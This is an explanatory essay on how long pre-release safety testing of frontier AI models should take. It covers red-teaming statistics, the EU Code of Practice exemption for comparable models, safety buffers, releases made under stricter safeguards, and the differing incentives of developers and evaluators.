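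Expert red-teaming is an extreme case of trials that depend on each other. An expert who asks a hundred questions, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 shared their discoveries as they worked, so they ran something closer to one trial than to 19.

The calculation also covers only the methods the evaluators tried, so the model might still succeed on its first attempt with a better scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI capabilities, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

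Better methods can also save time. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that finds a dangerous ability 90% of the time when a model has it, and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model has the ability fall to a ninth of what they were. A benchmark that has to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 attempts in a row without a success to lower the odds as much. Two separate teams could each run a campaign in the same week, and if neither found anything, the odds would fall to 1/81 of their starting value.

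Kaur made up these rates to illustrate the mathematics. To measure the real ones, evaluators would have to try their methods on models known to have the ability and models known to lack it. Kaur believes almost no laboratories report such rates. Until they do, evaluators will struggle to tell whether a week of red-teaming that finds nothing provides as much evidence as 4,400 prompts or only 40.

### Minor updates and new kinds of model

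Evaluators can save even more time on a minor update by relying on what they know about the previous version. They can't do this with a new kind of model, as METR found with o1-preview.

The EU's Code of Practice makes this into a rule. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, its safety chapter, exempt a developer from arranging an independent outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer decides this separately for each type of risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

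- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code came out or have completed the full assessment, with the developer judging its risks acceptable and sending a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other good reason to think it unsafe. If the comparison is uncertain, the developer must leave a wide safety margin. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

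These conditions seem sensible, and they probably stop a developer from comparing each model with the last one indefinitely, because a model that skipped part of the assessment doesn't count as having completed it. However, an older model can serve as a reference without having gone through the full process. Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing two models once both solve nearly every task, because two scores of 98% could hide a large difference in ability.

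Comparing two models can take longer than testing one. According to Kaur, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model. For a single model, 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to conclude that the rate is below 1%.

Most new flagship models score higher than the ones they replace, so the exemption will mainly apply to smaller models and light revisions. Sacks wanted something similar for the American review, but the Code has written conditions.

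### Distance from the danger level

In the earlier example, a developer adds safeguards when a model scores 50%. If the model succeeds in one of ten attempts, the developer can be fairly confident that it is below that threshold, since a model at 50% would do that badly only about 1% of the time. If it succeeds in 45% of attempts, the developer needs more than 500 attempts to be similarly confident.

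*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers leave a buffer, measured in effective compute or in months, and choose test results that would show a model is still at least that far from the danger level. The buffer lets them use less precise tests, but they have to act sooner. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also recommends conservative margins, because someone may find a prompt or scaffold that the evaluators missed.

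The required time also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and harm rates of 0.5% and 1% start out equally likely, it takes 915 clean results to accept the lower rate. For rates a hundred times smaller, it takes about 92,000. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about how long to test it, if one thinks a missed bioweapons capability would be catastrophic and the other thinks it would be merely bad.

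### Adding safeguards without proof

A developer whose model is near the danger level can also stop trying to prove that the model is below it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model had reached its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. That August, OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

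This can save weeks of elicitation, or even a human uplift trial, but some testing is still necessary. The developer now depends on its safeguards, so it has to test whether they work. It also has to rule out the next level up, as Anthropic said it had done for Opus 4. The safeguards must also already exist, and building them may take months.

This approach has drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate scientists, even though the danger may not be real. The public also learns less about what the model can do, because the developer has less reason to find out. The approach hardly works for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. It also hardly works for danger levels that nobody has good safeguards for yet, where assuming the worst means not releasing the model.

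Still, for a closed model with filters ready, this is often a better use of a month than trying to show that a success rate is 45% rather than 50%.

### Twenty business days and 30 days

Twenty business days span about 28 calendar days, so the EU and US testing periods, one of 20 business days and the other of 30 calendar days, are almost the same length. This does not necessarily mean that the EU and US agree on how long testing takes.

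The Code's figure is an example of how much time is enough for evaluators to prepare and carry out their work, whereas the figure in the White House order is only a maximum for government access.

The amount of testing differs too. The American review covers hacking, while the Code names four risks that every developer must consider: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If each risk took 20 business days to test, four teams working in parallel could finish in four weeks, but a single team would need 16.

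Samwald and colleagues also use 20 business days as their example of how long a developer might keep open a public call for outside evaluators. A developer that waited for the finished model before opening the call could spend four weeks looking for evaluators and another four on the testing.

### Who benefits from a short or long estimate

Developers lose sales and may fall behind competitors while they wait, so they have an interest in short estimates. BGR reported that some industry officials wanted the US government to have only 14 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes a shorter window with no licensing requirement as more favourable to industry. However, a large developer could sometimes gain from a long and expensive standard if smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet it.

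Evaluators, by contrast, benefit from a longer testing window, which gives them more paid work and influence and makes them less likely to miss something embarrassing. Researchers who run uplift trials benefit when people consider such trials necessary.

Within a government, security agencies may want months with a powerful hacking model to fix their own systems, while officials worried about China may want it released quickly. The Code's figure of twenty days also came out of negotiations, and may partly reflect what the participants could accept. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Code's chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and researchers.

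METR would like more time with models, but that doesn't settle whether it is right that simple scaffolds understated o3's abilities. Sacks's claim that a review can run alongside other work also has to be judged on the evidence. Asking both sides for specifics is more useful than weighing their interests. A developer that considers a week sufficient should be able to say what success rate the week's tests would rule out, and with which methods. An evaluator who wants four weeks should be able to say what the fourth week is for, and what result would change the decision to release.

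### Short tests checked by longer ones

The best way to find out whether a week of testing is enough would be to test a model for a week, test the same model for much longer, and see whether the conclusion about its danger changes. No published study seems to have done this and found that the longer test changed the conclusion.

Better scaffolds improved o1-preview's results after METR's short evaluation, and a higher token limit greatly raised AISI's estimates for hacking tasks, though this required more computing, not necessarily more weeks of work. Neither case shows that a developer would have made a different release decision if it had waited, and METR's further checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not change its conclusion.

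The lack of such a study is only weak evidence that short tests are good enough, because evaluators rarely have a reason to return to an old model when there is a new one to test. They could retest a model six months after its release without delaying any launch. But the public version would refuse many of the most important questions, so the developer would have to keep the original helpful-only version available.
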